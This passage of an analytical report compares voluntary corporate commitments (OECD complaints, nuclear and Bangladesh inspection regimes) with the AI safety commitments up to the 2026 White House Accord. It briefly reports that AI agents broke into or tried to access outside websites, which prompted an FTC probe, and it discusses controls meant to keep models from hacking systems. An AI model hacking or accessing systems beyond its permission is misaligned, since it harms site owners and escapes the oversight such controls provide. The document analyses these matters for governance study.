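Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that it will break a precise promise. If it does, there is a 30% chance that a regulator or shareholder will prove it, which would cost the company $50 million. The expected cost is 0.1 × 0.3 × $50 million, or $1.5 million. A vague promise avoids this cost, so precision pays only if customers, investors or officials value it at more than $1.5 million. If they reward vague and precise promises equally, the vague one is cheaper. The expected cost is lower for a company that expects to keep its promise, but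 it isn't zero, because the company could still break the promise by mistake.

This effect has limits, since many companies publish numerical climate targets despite the legal risk. Judges also have a good reason to protect general statements. If every breach of an ethics code could lead to a fraud case, companies might stop publishing codes, and employees would lose whatever guidance the codes give.

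Legislators can also make vague promises legally riskier than detailed ones. A 2024 EU directive does this for claims about a product's or company's future environmental performance, such as a promise to become climate neutral. Since 27 September 2026, such a claim can count as misleading if the company does not support it with clear and verifiable commitments, a detailed plan with measurable and dated targets, and regular checks by an independent expert. The rule does not cover promises about AI safety.

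### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, one day after technology leaders signed the White House Accord, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The investigation had been under way for months, according to a New York Post report cited by Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. It followed a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into or tried to access outside websites.

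On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, orders to hand over information before any lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each was more than 50 pages long and that the agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). As of 4 November, the FTC had not announced any formal action against either company or a date for the testimony.

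The FTC's investigation probably concerns at least some of the companies' statements about safety. *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports that the agency is looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts, and investigators who suspect deception would want to compare marketing materials with records of safeguards and incidents. But the FTC has not announced that it is examining the White House commitments or the companies' frontier safety frameworks. It could also bring a case for unfairness alone, which would not require a false statement. It would have to show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that outweighed any benefits.

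Eight states have gone further and sued OpenAI. Their attorneys general filed separate cases on 14 October under state consumer protection laws, accusing the company of misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety while exposing children and other vulnerable people to dangerous advice, TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and wants to restrict tests of advanced models until OpenAI adds safeguards, according to Stan (2026), *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. OpenAI has defended its safety measures. The central complaint is about what OpenAI told users of a product, which is a more familiar kind of consumer case than one about a promise to a government on future models.

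Anthropic may soon have to consider shareholders as well. Infobae reports that on the day the FTC's demand for testimony became known, the company applied to sell shares to the public and warned in its filing that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Once the shares are trading, investors who lose money after a safety failure could bring the kind of claim that failed against Cigna. Their chances would depend partly on how specific Anthropic's safety statements had been.

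## How much do reporting, complaints and inspection add?

Wal-Mart's supplier code gave the workers who sued over it no legally enforceable promise. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises do not bind companies either, but they come with a complaints procedure. Since 2000, people who believe a company has broken the Guidelines have been able to complain to a government office, free of charge and without a lawyer. Governments built this system in steps over almost fifty years, while the Guidelines remained recommendations.

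### How the OECD Guidelines acquired procedures

The first version of the OECD Guidelines, from 1976, had no national bodies to promote it or hear complaints. In 1984 governments created National Contact Points, many of them small offices inside a ministry, to make the Guidelines better known. A revision in 2000 gave them the task of handling complaints. The 2011 revision added human rights and asked companies to carry out due diligence, meaning to look for harm in their own operations and supply chains and deal with it. In 2023 governments formally allowed contact points to state whether a company had observed the Guidelines, which several were already doing. According to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), 52 countries now have a contact point.

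The legal duties in this system fall on governments. A country that adheres to the Guidelines must set up a contact point, but a company can ignore a complaint against it. Since 1976, the Guidelines have risen on two of Abbott and colleagues' three scales, precision and delegation, but companies still have no legal obligation to follow them.

Contact points had received 100 complaints by 2005 and 500 by 2019. They received 120 in 2025, more than double the previous yearly record, and individuals filed 71% of those. This growth is weak evidence of how companies behave, since it may only mean that more people have heard of the procedure. Unlike toxic releases in the United States, companies' compliance with the Guidelines is not measured every year, so researchers cannot easily compare conduct before and after each reform. Most of the evidence concerns what happens to complaints.

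### From complaint to follow-up

In April 2021 an international alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch contact point about Uber, which has its international headquarters in Amsterdam. Complainants can go to the contact point in the country where the problem arose or in the company's home country. If several countries are involved, their contact points first agree on which will lead.

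The contact point then makes an initial assessment of whether the issues deserve further examination. Many complaints end at this stage. Contact points had accepted 30 of the 56 complaints they closed in 2025. They had accepted 86% of those from campaign groups but only 39% of those from individuals, who may find it harder to build a case or may misunderstand what a contact point can do.

If the contact point accepts the complaint, it offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation. The drivers and Uber could not agree on the terms for mediation, so it never began. In other cases the company refuses to take part, which accounted for 39% of the failures to reach agreement in 2025, down from 64% in 2023. However, bringing more companies into mediation has not produced more settlements. Only a quarter of the mediated cases in 2025 led to an agreement, compared with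 73% in 2023, although both percentages come from small numbers of cases.

The contact point closes the case with a public final statement, which may include recommendations and a finding on whether the company observed the Guidelines. In May 2025, four years after the complaint, the Dutch contact point found that Uber had not done enough to check whether drivers earned a living wage, that its methods of blocking drivers from the app were not transparent or fair enough, and that it had not properly involved drivers in decisions that affected them. The contact point recommended changes but could not order any. It planned to follow up a year later.

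Such delays are common. Cases that ended in 2025 took 29 months on average, against a guideline of 12 to 14 months. The contact points that people trust most may become the most overloaded. The OECD's *Dutch NCP is trusted and effective* (2026) summarises a review by other countries, which found that the Dutch contact point was under pressure from its heavy caseload.

A company that refuses to take part in a complaint process can still be penalised. When the mining company China Gold did not engage with a complaint, the Canadian contact point announced that this would count against it if it asked the Canadian government for help with trade or export finance. This sanction matters only to companies that want such help.

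### What 81 environmental complaints achieved

The most detailed record covers 81 complaints under the Guidelines' environment chapter that contact points concluded between 2000 and April 2025. They took 28.7 months on average. A single complaint can appear in several rows of the table.

| What happened | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The company declined mediation or similar talks | 22 | 27.2% |
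| The complainant declined | 6 | 7.4% |
| The two sides reached an agreement through the contact point | 20, of which 6 were partial | 24.7% |
| The contact point made recommendations | 53 | 65.4% |
| The contact point ruled on whether the company had observed the Guidelines | 21 | 25.9% |
| The contact point followed up | 31 | 38.3% |

Contact points ruled on 21 complaints. They found that the company had breached the Guidelines in 11 and observed them in nine, and they could not decide in one. The two sides settled another eight complaints privately. The sample leaves out complaints that contact points rejected at the start, so someone who files a complaint is less likely to reach an agreement than these figures imply.

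It is much less clear what companies did afterwards. Follow-up reports were available for only 15 complaints. According to these reports, companies complied fully with the recommendations in three cases, partially in eight and not at all in three. The remaining report did not assess compliance. Other companies may have followed the contact point's recommendations without any public record of it. But a company that expects no follow-up can accept a recommendation and then not act on it.

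Follow-up remains weak. Contact points planned to follow up on 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, but in 2025 they reported following up on only six. Two companies had carried out all the recommendations and two had carried out none. In the other two cases, the contact point reported what each side said without drawing a conclusion.

Only five of the 244 recommendations in the 81 cases dealt with repairing harm that had already occurred, for example through a clean-up or compensation. Many were about consulting local people or giving them more information. A mining company could follow such advice in full and still leave a river polluted. Some contact points believe their role is to improve future conduct, not to judge the past, although the Guidelines do not set that limit.

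Contact points also disagree about whether they should rule on breaches. Thirteen of them, which handled 34 of the complaints, issued no rulings. The American, Brazilian and South Korean offices see themselves as places for reaching agreement. Contact points that issue rulings had an average agreement rate only about half that of the others. In theory, the prospect of a public ruling should make a company more willing to settle, because investors, lenders or government buyers may react to a finding of breach. But campaign groups may hold out for a public ruling where they can get one. They may also take their most bitter disputes to the offices that are willing to rule, in which case the rulings themselves would not be lowering the agreement rate.

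Mediation has another drawback for campaigners, because both sides normally have to keep it confidential. Some groups withdrew for this reason, and others leaked what they had learned. Confidentiality lets a company make an offer without appearing to admit guilt, but it removes the publicity that might have made the company negotiate.

### Do complaints help the people who make them?

OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that monitors the contact points, examined 250 complaints from the procedure's first 15 years. SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system* reports that only three, or about 1%, had improved conditions for the victims. Another 13% had some other benefit, such as a better company policy. OECD Watch wants governments to strengthen the system, so it has a reason to stress the failures. Its count also includes complaints that contact points rejected,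 which makes it broader than the environmental record. Even so, OECD Watch applies a more demanding test, because a mediator can count an agreement to keep talking as a success even if the complainants still lack clean water or have not got their jobs back.

More recent results vary greatly by country. In 2024, contact points facilitated three agreements in complaints by communities and campaign groups, and the parties reached a fourth outside the procedure, according to OECD Watch's *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024*. The report attributes the good results to a small minority of contact points and says most of the others give neither companies nor campaigners a real incentive to take part.

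The Dutch National Contact Point (NCP) is one of the most active, so it is a favourable test of the complaints procedure. For *The effectiveness of the OECD Guidelines' NCP procedure*, Mayar and Maas (2024) interviewed people who had taken part in its cases. Most of the effects they found involved solving the problem in dispute, while effects on companies' wider behaviour and benefits to society seemed limited.

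Defenders of the system most often cite another Dutch case. In 2015, 168 former employees of Bralima, Heineken's subsidiary in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, complained that the company had dismissed them unlawfully with the permission of a rebel movement. The Dutch contact point arranged mediation with the help of embassies. After about a year and a half, the two sides reached an agreement and the workers received compensation. Nyenrode's *OECD Guidelines grievance procedure could be improved* reports that Heineken also promised to develop new policies for doing business in unstable countries and conflict zones.

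The workers probably had few other ways to get money from Heineken, so the procedure very likely helped them. But the case is far from typical. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2020) lists it among 20 notable cases selected from more than 500. The complainants were a known group whose loss money could partly make good, which is less clearly true of people living beside a polluted river. Sund (2023), in *Governance Beyond Borders*, analysed 233 complaints and found that those about a company's conduct abroad were less likely to end in agreement, though only after 2011. Her comparison of two complaints against the Dutch bank ING pointed to a lack of trust between the parties as one likely reason.

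### When do companies that promise to police themselves do so?

A complaint usually comes after someone has been harmed, and only if that person knows where to send it. Inspection can find a problem earlier. Self-inspection is the cheapest kind, and since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has encouraged it by reducing or waiving penalties for companies that find their own breaches, report them promptly and correct them.

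*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined whether companies kept their commitments to regulate themselves, using records of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through, and to improve their compliance, when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were also less likely to follow through.

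The first two results can both be true because surveillance and threats work differently. Frequent inspections continue after a company has made its promise, so managers have a reason to keep looking for problems. A threat may stop mattering once the company has signed, as it does for the impatient company in Glachant's model. Short and Toffel suggest another explanation, that explicit threats undermine managers' own wish to obey the law.

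The result for poor performers is discouraging because those are the companies regulators most need to change. Nash and Howard found a similar pattern in Responsible Care. Neither joining the programme nor being inspected was random in Short and Toffel's study, so other differences between facilities may explain part of the pattern they found. Still, their evidence gives little support to the idea that self-policing can replace government inspectors.

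### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear power companies went further and created their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. The industry believed that a serious accident at one plant could close all the others, and Joseph Rees named his 1994 study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, after that belief.

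Teams from the institute, which include staff on loan from other plants, spend about two weeks at each plant roughly every two years. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work and grade the plant against detailed standards. The report goes to the company's chief executive, not to the public. Chief executives learn one another's results at a yearly meeting, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. In the terms of the ten-firm example, the inspections make detection likely, and embarrassment and higher premiums are the penalty.

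Those penalties were not always enough. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little in response. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticism to the company's board, and the two most senior executives left in 1988. Rees concludes that the institute's authority depends heavily on the regulator behind it. A company that ignores its peers knows that the regulator can close its plant.

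Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of equipment failures and operating mistakes, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. But all the plants were members of the institute, so there were no outsiders to compare them with, and the regulator had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The institute probably contributed to the fall, but nobody can tell how much.

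Two sets of inspectors can also miss the same danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had been growing for years, and neither the institute nor the federal regulator had caught it.

Other industries would find this arrangement hard to copy. Nuclear operators sell electricity in largely separate regions, use similar equipment and depend on one another's safety record, so they can share technical details that chemical companies would keep from competitors. Keeping the reports secret encourages plant staff to be frank, but it means the public must rely on the regulator to know whether the inspections are any good.

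### Two inspection programmes in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had checked labour conditions in at least two of the factories for foreign buyers, but had not assessed whether the building was structurally sound.

Clothing companies responded with two programmes, which ran side by side for five years. Both sent engineers to check buildings, wiring and fire protection, and published the repairs each factory had to make.

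| | Accord on Fire and Building Safety | Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 200 companies, mostly European, and two international union federations | At most 29 companies, mostly North American |
| Control | Companies and unions had equal votes | Mainly the companies |
| Factories | About 1,600 | Between 600 and 700 |
| Who could enforce the companies' promises | Unions, through binding arbitration | Other members, with no role for unions |
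| Penalty for a factory that refused repairs | Loss of all members' orders | Loss of all members' orders |
| Repairs complete by late 2018, by the programme's own count | About 90% | 93% |

The similar repair rates are weaker evidence against the need for a legally binding agreement than they seem. Several hundred factories supplied members of both programmes, so each programme's figure includes repairs that the other may have brought about. Both programmes also stopped working with factories that made too little progress, which removes some of the worst cases from the final percentages. In 2016 labour rights groups compared the Alliance's claims with the Accord's records for factories that both covered. They accused the Alliance of describing factories that had missed deadlines for important repairs as "on track".

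The Accord and the Alliance treated factories in much the same way, and a factory owner had the same reason to fix a fire door under either. They differed in what happened if a clothing company failed to do its own part, such as helping suppliers to pay for repairs. In 2016 the unions took two companies to arbitration in The Hague under the Accord. Both settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at its suppliers. Unions could not take members of the Alliance to arbitration. These cases are the clearest evidence of what the Accord's legal force added, though we can't tell from them how many other companies kept their promises to avoid arbitration.

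Repair rates measure compliance, not effects on workers. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) uses Bangladesh's national labour surveys to compare garment workers with workers in other industries before and after the collapse. Working conditions in the garment industry improved by about 0.8 standard deviations relative to the others, which is a large change. This improvement cannot be attributed to the inspections alone, because the government had also raised the minimum wage and foreign buyers had become more cautious about subcontractors.

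Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) has a stronger design but addresses a narrower question. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many had ignored it. Working with the Alliance, Boudreau randomly chose which of 84 factories would come under pressure to comply first. The pressure made factories significantly more likely to comply and slightly improved measures of safety. The gains were larger in factories with better management. Because the order was random, differences between the owners cannot easily explain the result. The study is good evidence that buyers can enforce a rule on their suppliers, even in a programme that companies run themselves.

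Neither study compares the Accord with the Alliance, and neither establishes how many lives the repairs saved. Serious fires and collapses are too rare for a simple count to show this. The inspections also left out some hazards. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory in the Accord, and killed 13 people. The Accord's engineers had not checked it because their inspections did not cover boilers at the time.

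### What the inspector can cost the company

Nearly all these programmes use inspectors or auditors, but the consequences of their findings varied widely. A factory in Bangladesh could lose most of its customers if it refused repairs. A nuclear plant faced higher insurance premiums, and the regulator could close it. Responsible Care's auditors had no pollution limit to enforce, and a contact point's recommendation usually has no consequence at all. Procedures like the last two can still produce useful information, but a company has little reason to act on that information unless someone else does.

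It also matters who chooses and pays the inspector. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, so the auditors depended on the factories for their next contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in which some factories, chosen at random, received an auditor picked by lot. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

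Reporting on its own is the weakest of the three procedures when the company decides what to publish, as with the 2020 climate targets. It is more useful when the law requires the data or an inspector can check it. Complaints can lead to compensation for a particular person, which reports and inspections normally do not. It is doubtful that complaints deter companies while companies can decline to take part and few contact points follow up afterwards.

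The outside authority can be private. In Bangladesh, clothing companies had enough power over their suppliers to get most repairs done. But a buyer can use this power only to enforce its suppliers' promises, not its own. For promises about a company's own conduct, the Accord and the nuclear industry are stronger cases. Unions could take a company to arbitration under the Accord, and a federal agency could withdraw a nuclear company's permission to operate.

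## How are the voluntary AI safety commitments designed?

The main voluntary AI safety commitments are not backed by an outside authority comparable to the arbitrators in Bangladesh or the US nuclear regulator. But they differ in what they require, and the later ones include procedures that the first one lacked.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to:

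1. test models by having staff and outsiders try to make them do harm (red-teaming), including in biology and cybersecurity;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with governments and with one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses;
5. help people recognise sound and images that AI has generated;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
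7. prioritise research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as disease and climate change.

The sixth commitment is the easiest to check. Companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", with the results of safety tests, and anyone can see whether a report exists. But each company decides which of its releases are significant, and it may withhold results on dangerous capabilities if it thinks publishing them would be irresponsible.

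For commitments that mention particular models, the scope clause in the July text covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", while the one in the September text covers only models more powerful than the company's own best model.

Suppose the best model on the market in July 2023 scored 100 on some measure of capability, and a smaller company's best model scored 70. Under the July clause, the smaller company could release a model scoring 95 without testing it or publishing a report. The September clause covers any new model from that company that scores above 70. Neither clause would cover a new model from the market leader that scored 95, because the leader's best model already scores 100. The September clause can therefore cover one company's model and exempt another's equally capable one, although both might be equally useful to someone planning an attack.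 Companies often sell smaller, cheaper models alongside their best ones, and the smaller models can reach more people.

The July clause is also unclear about whether "current" refers to the day a company signed or the day it releases a model. If it means the signing date, the clause soon covers nearly every major release, because the whole industry overtakes the models of July 2023. If it means the release date, the clause covers only models that surpass every model already released. The clause lists GPT-4 and other models of the time as examples, which favours the signing date.

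The commitments contain no deadline and name no responsible officer. Companies intend them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but the text does not specify who decides when that has happened.

### What the Seoul commitments added

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Each of the sixteen signatories committed to publishing a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which took place in February 2025.

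In its framework, the company has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It must explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. It must also set out how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. According to a note to the text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

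If a company cannot bring the risk below the threshold, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The White House commitments of the year before contain no similar promise. To keep the promise in such a case, a company would have to give up a product on which it might have spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

However, the company controls everything that leads up to that point. It sets the threshold, chooses the test, interprets the result and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It could set the threshold so high that no model comes near it. Under the commitments, companies should seek advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

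The Seoul text also requires companies to assign internal responsibility for the work and to be open about how they carry it out. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would do more harm than good. They must explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess their models and their adherence to the framework, so a company can comply by saying that outsiders play no part.

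The Seoul commitments were also the first of these joint texts to cover changes to a company's approach. Companies may revise it as the science develops if they publish the changes and their reasons. They don't have to give advance notice or get anyone's consent.

### How a company's own framework works

A frontier safety framework turns these general duties into a series of decisions. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. One threshold in the May 2025 version was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a similar threshold, called "High", for biological and chemical threats. A higher level, "Critical", covered models that could create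 entirely new routes to severe harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The company tests new models to see whether they have reached a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment when the effective computing power used to train a model had grown at least fourfold since the last assessment, or when six months' worth of improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, runs early-warning tests so that it can prepare before a model reaches what it calls a critical capability level.

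A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, mainly of two kinds. One stops users from getting dangerous help, for example by blocking certain answers, and the other stops thieves from copying the model. OpenAI required safeguards before it released a model at the High level. For a model at the Critical level, it also required them during development.

The thresholds are more specific than "ongoing reduction" in the chemical industry's code, but applying them still takes a lot of judgement. Suppose volunteers using a model get 40% of the steps in a weapons-planning exercise right, while volunteers with only an internet search get 25%. The framework sets no figure for significant help, so someone has to decide whether the extra 15 percentage points qualify.

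At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate decided, although a board committee could overrule that decision. Google relied on internal councils to approve its response when a model triggered a warning.

The companies' leaders largely control the rules. Anthropic's board could amend its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors and have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic had to publish any change before it took effect. At OpenAI, changes to the framework went through the same internal process as other decisions about it. A company close to a threshold can therefore change the threshold if its leaders agree.

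Anthropic's policy also provided for a yearly outside review, but the company commissioned the review and expected it to focus on whether staff had followed the procedures. Such a reviewer could confirm that every required meeting had taken place without assessing whether the safeguards were strong enough. The auditors who certified chemical companies under Responsible Care after 2005 worked in much the same way.

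### The G7 code and the OECD's questionnaire

The G7 governments, rather than companies, wrote the Hiroshima Process code of conduct. They published it in October 2023 for all "organizations developing advanced AI systems". Its eleven actions overlap heavily with the White House commitments but also cover other areas, such as protecting personal data and intellectual property. Much of the wording is very broad. The first action, for example, asks organisations to take "appropriate measures" to identify and reduce risks, and an outsider would struggle to show that a company had failed to do so.

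The code had no list of signatories and no reporting procedure when it appeared, although the G7 promised to develop ways of monitoring it. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for this purpose. Participating companies answer a seven-section questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers.

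Asking every company the same questions makes their answers easier to compare than the uneven progress reports under England's Responsibility Deal, which could hardly be compared at all. But the companies describe their own conduct, and no auditor checks the answers. The OECD set an April 2025 deadline for the first round of reports, but a company that sent nothing had not broken any commitment. The code also has no complaint procedure, unlike the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises.

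### Four layers of control in the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits on one page. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the July 2023 commitments, did not sign.

The first layer is internal controls on models during training and use. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, these controls must monitor models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This last goal is the easiest in the document to check, because the victim of a break-in has evidence outside the AI company's control. The company could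 still reply that it promised robust controls, not a perfect result.

An internal team then checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" does a similar check, and an independent committee of the board receives both reports. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* adds that the companies will meet regularly to update their safety standards as models become more capable.

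The outside auditor is the main advance on earlier texts. The White House commitments of 2023 brought in outside experts to test models, whereas this auditor examines the company's whole system of controls. But the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company's monitoring system is supposed to catch half of all attempted break-ins and does so, the auditor could report that it works. The text doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for judging whether half is enough.

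### Who chooses the auditor, and who sees the results?

The Accord leaves most practical questions about the audit open. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it does not establish who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, how the auditor should test or whether anyone must publish the results. Business Standard notes that the government does not appoint an auditor and that there is no single testing method.

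On 3 December 2026, US officials met the six signatories, with SpaceX attending in place of its subsidiary xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced that the companies would "hire an external auditor". Presumably, each company will choose and pay its own. The Gujarat experiment suggests this is risky, because auditors there became far more truthful when factories no longer chose or paid them.

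Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how an audit could mislead without anyone lying. A developer and an audit firm agree on a narrow examination of the developer's safety controls. The firm runs its tests and writes a favourable report, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. The firm might also have helped design the controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and reports that state clearly what they left out. Her company sells AI audits and would probably gain from such rules, but the text does contain the gap she describes.

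Companies do not have to publish the audit reports. The National Law Review observes that the public may have to rely on what the companies say about whether their systems passed. The board committee will see the reports, but the Accord does not specify what the committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. The committee could order a delay, ask for more tests or accept the risk.

No government agency supervises the Accord. On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its leaders as Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and two other officials. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies,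 according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Applying those laws could eventually matter more to the companies than the Accord does, but it would not be a penalty for breaking the Accord. The Federal Trade Commission is separately investigating some of the signatories under consumer law.

### The deadlines of December 2026

The original page contained no dates. At the meeting on 3 December the companies accepted several:

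| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make a general intention specific enough for a journalist to ask about on 1 January. They came only nine weeks after the signing, while governments took decades to add procedures to the OECD Guidelines.

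However, a company could meet every one of them before any audit takes place. The deadline is only for hiring the auditor, and CNA reports no date for a first audit. Companies also have a month longer to set their minimum standards than to hire the auditor who will presumably check them. The word "internal" suggests that each company may write its own standards, although the regular meetings could produce common ones. The promise about the board committee is the weakest because companies only aim to hold the meeting, so a company that tried and failed would still have kept its promise.

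### The five texts compared

The table applies the eight conditions for a checkable promise to each text. "Partly" means a text addresses a condition but leaves an important part of it to the company. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten, represents the company frameworks. It was more detailed than most, so many others would score lower. Results in the last row depend mainly on who signed the text, not on its wording.

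| Condition | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Anthropic's policy, 2025 | G7 code and OECD reports | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable goal | Partly: "internal and external red-teaming" | Partly: "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" | Partly: "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | No: "appropriate measures" | Partly: "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" |
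| Deadline | No: absent | Yes: "by the upcoming AI Summit in France" | Partly: "on approximately an annual basis", for the outside review | No: absent | Yes, since December: "by December 31, 2026" |
| Named owner | No: absent | Partly: "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" | Yes: "Responsible Scaling Officer" | Partly: "accountability and governance processes" | Yes: "independent committee of the board of directors" |
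| Public reporting | Yes: "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" | Partly: "provide public transparency", with exceptions | Yes: "publicly release key information" | Partly: "publicly report", but the questionnaire is optional | No: absent |
| Outside verification | Partly: "independent domain experts" | Partly: "independent third-party evaluators" | Partly: "commission a third-party review" | Partly: "independent external testing" | Partly: "independent external auditor or evaluator" |
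| Consequence for breach | No: absent | No: absent | No: absent | No: absent | No: absent |
| Rule for changing the promise | Partly: "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force" | Partly: "including their reasons, through public updates" | Partly: "approved by the Board of Directors" | No: "living document" | No: absent |
| Coverage of competitors | Partly: 16 companies by 2024 | Partly: 16 companies at first, one of them Chinese | No: one company | Partly: addressed to all developers, but nobody signs | Partly: six companies, all American |

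The clearest additions since 2023 are deadlines and responsible people. Companies can accept both fairly easily, because a board gives up little by setting up a committee, and a company can meet a deadline for publishing a framework whatever the framework contains. Outside verification has also broadened from testing models to examining a company's controls, but none of the five texts gives anyone other than the company a firm right to appoint the examiner.

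Public reporting has moved in the opposite direction. The Accord is the only one of the five without a continuing duty to report to the public. All of its six signatories except xAI also made the 2023 commitments, so they have already promised reports on their major models. But those reports cover what a model can do and how the company tested it, and they would not have to include an auditor's finding that the company's controls had failed.

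The more recent Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026, would fill part of this gap. It includes a promise to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of evaluations in a standard format. Developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. But they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the declaration sets no dates. Of the Accord's six signatories, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed the declaration. The US and Chinese governments did not sign, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the declaration.

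None of the five texts sets a consequence for breach. The Seoul promise to stop work on a dangerous model is a response to risk, and a company that broke it by releasing the model would face no penalty under the text. The 33/50 programme and the early English salt limits had no formal penalties either, but they did have numerical goals, which the AI texts lack. The AI texts also have no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory.

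### Is the flexibility justified?

The drafters had reasons for leaving so much open. The Seoul text refers to the "evolving state of the science", and the National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay relevant longer than detailed technical rules. President Trump gave a related reason for relying on what he called self-policing. He told reporters that frontier models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into" them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

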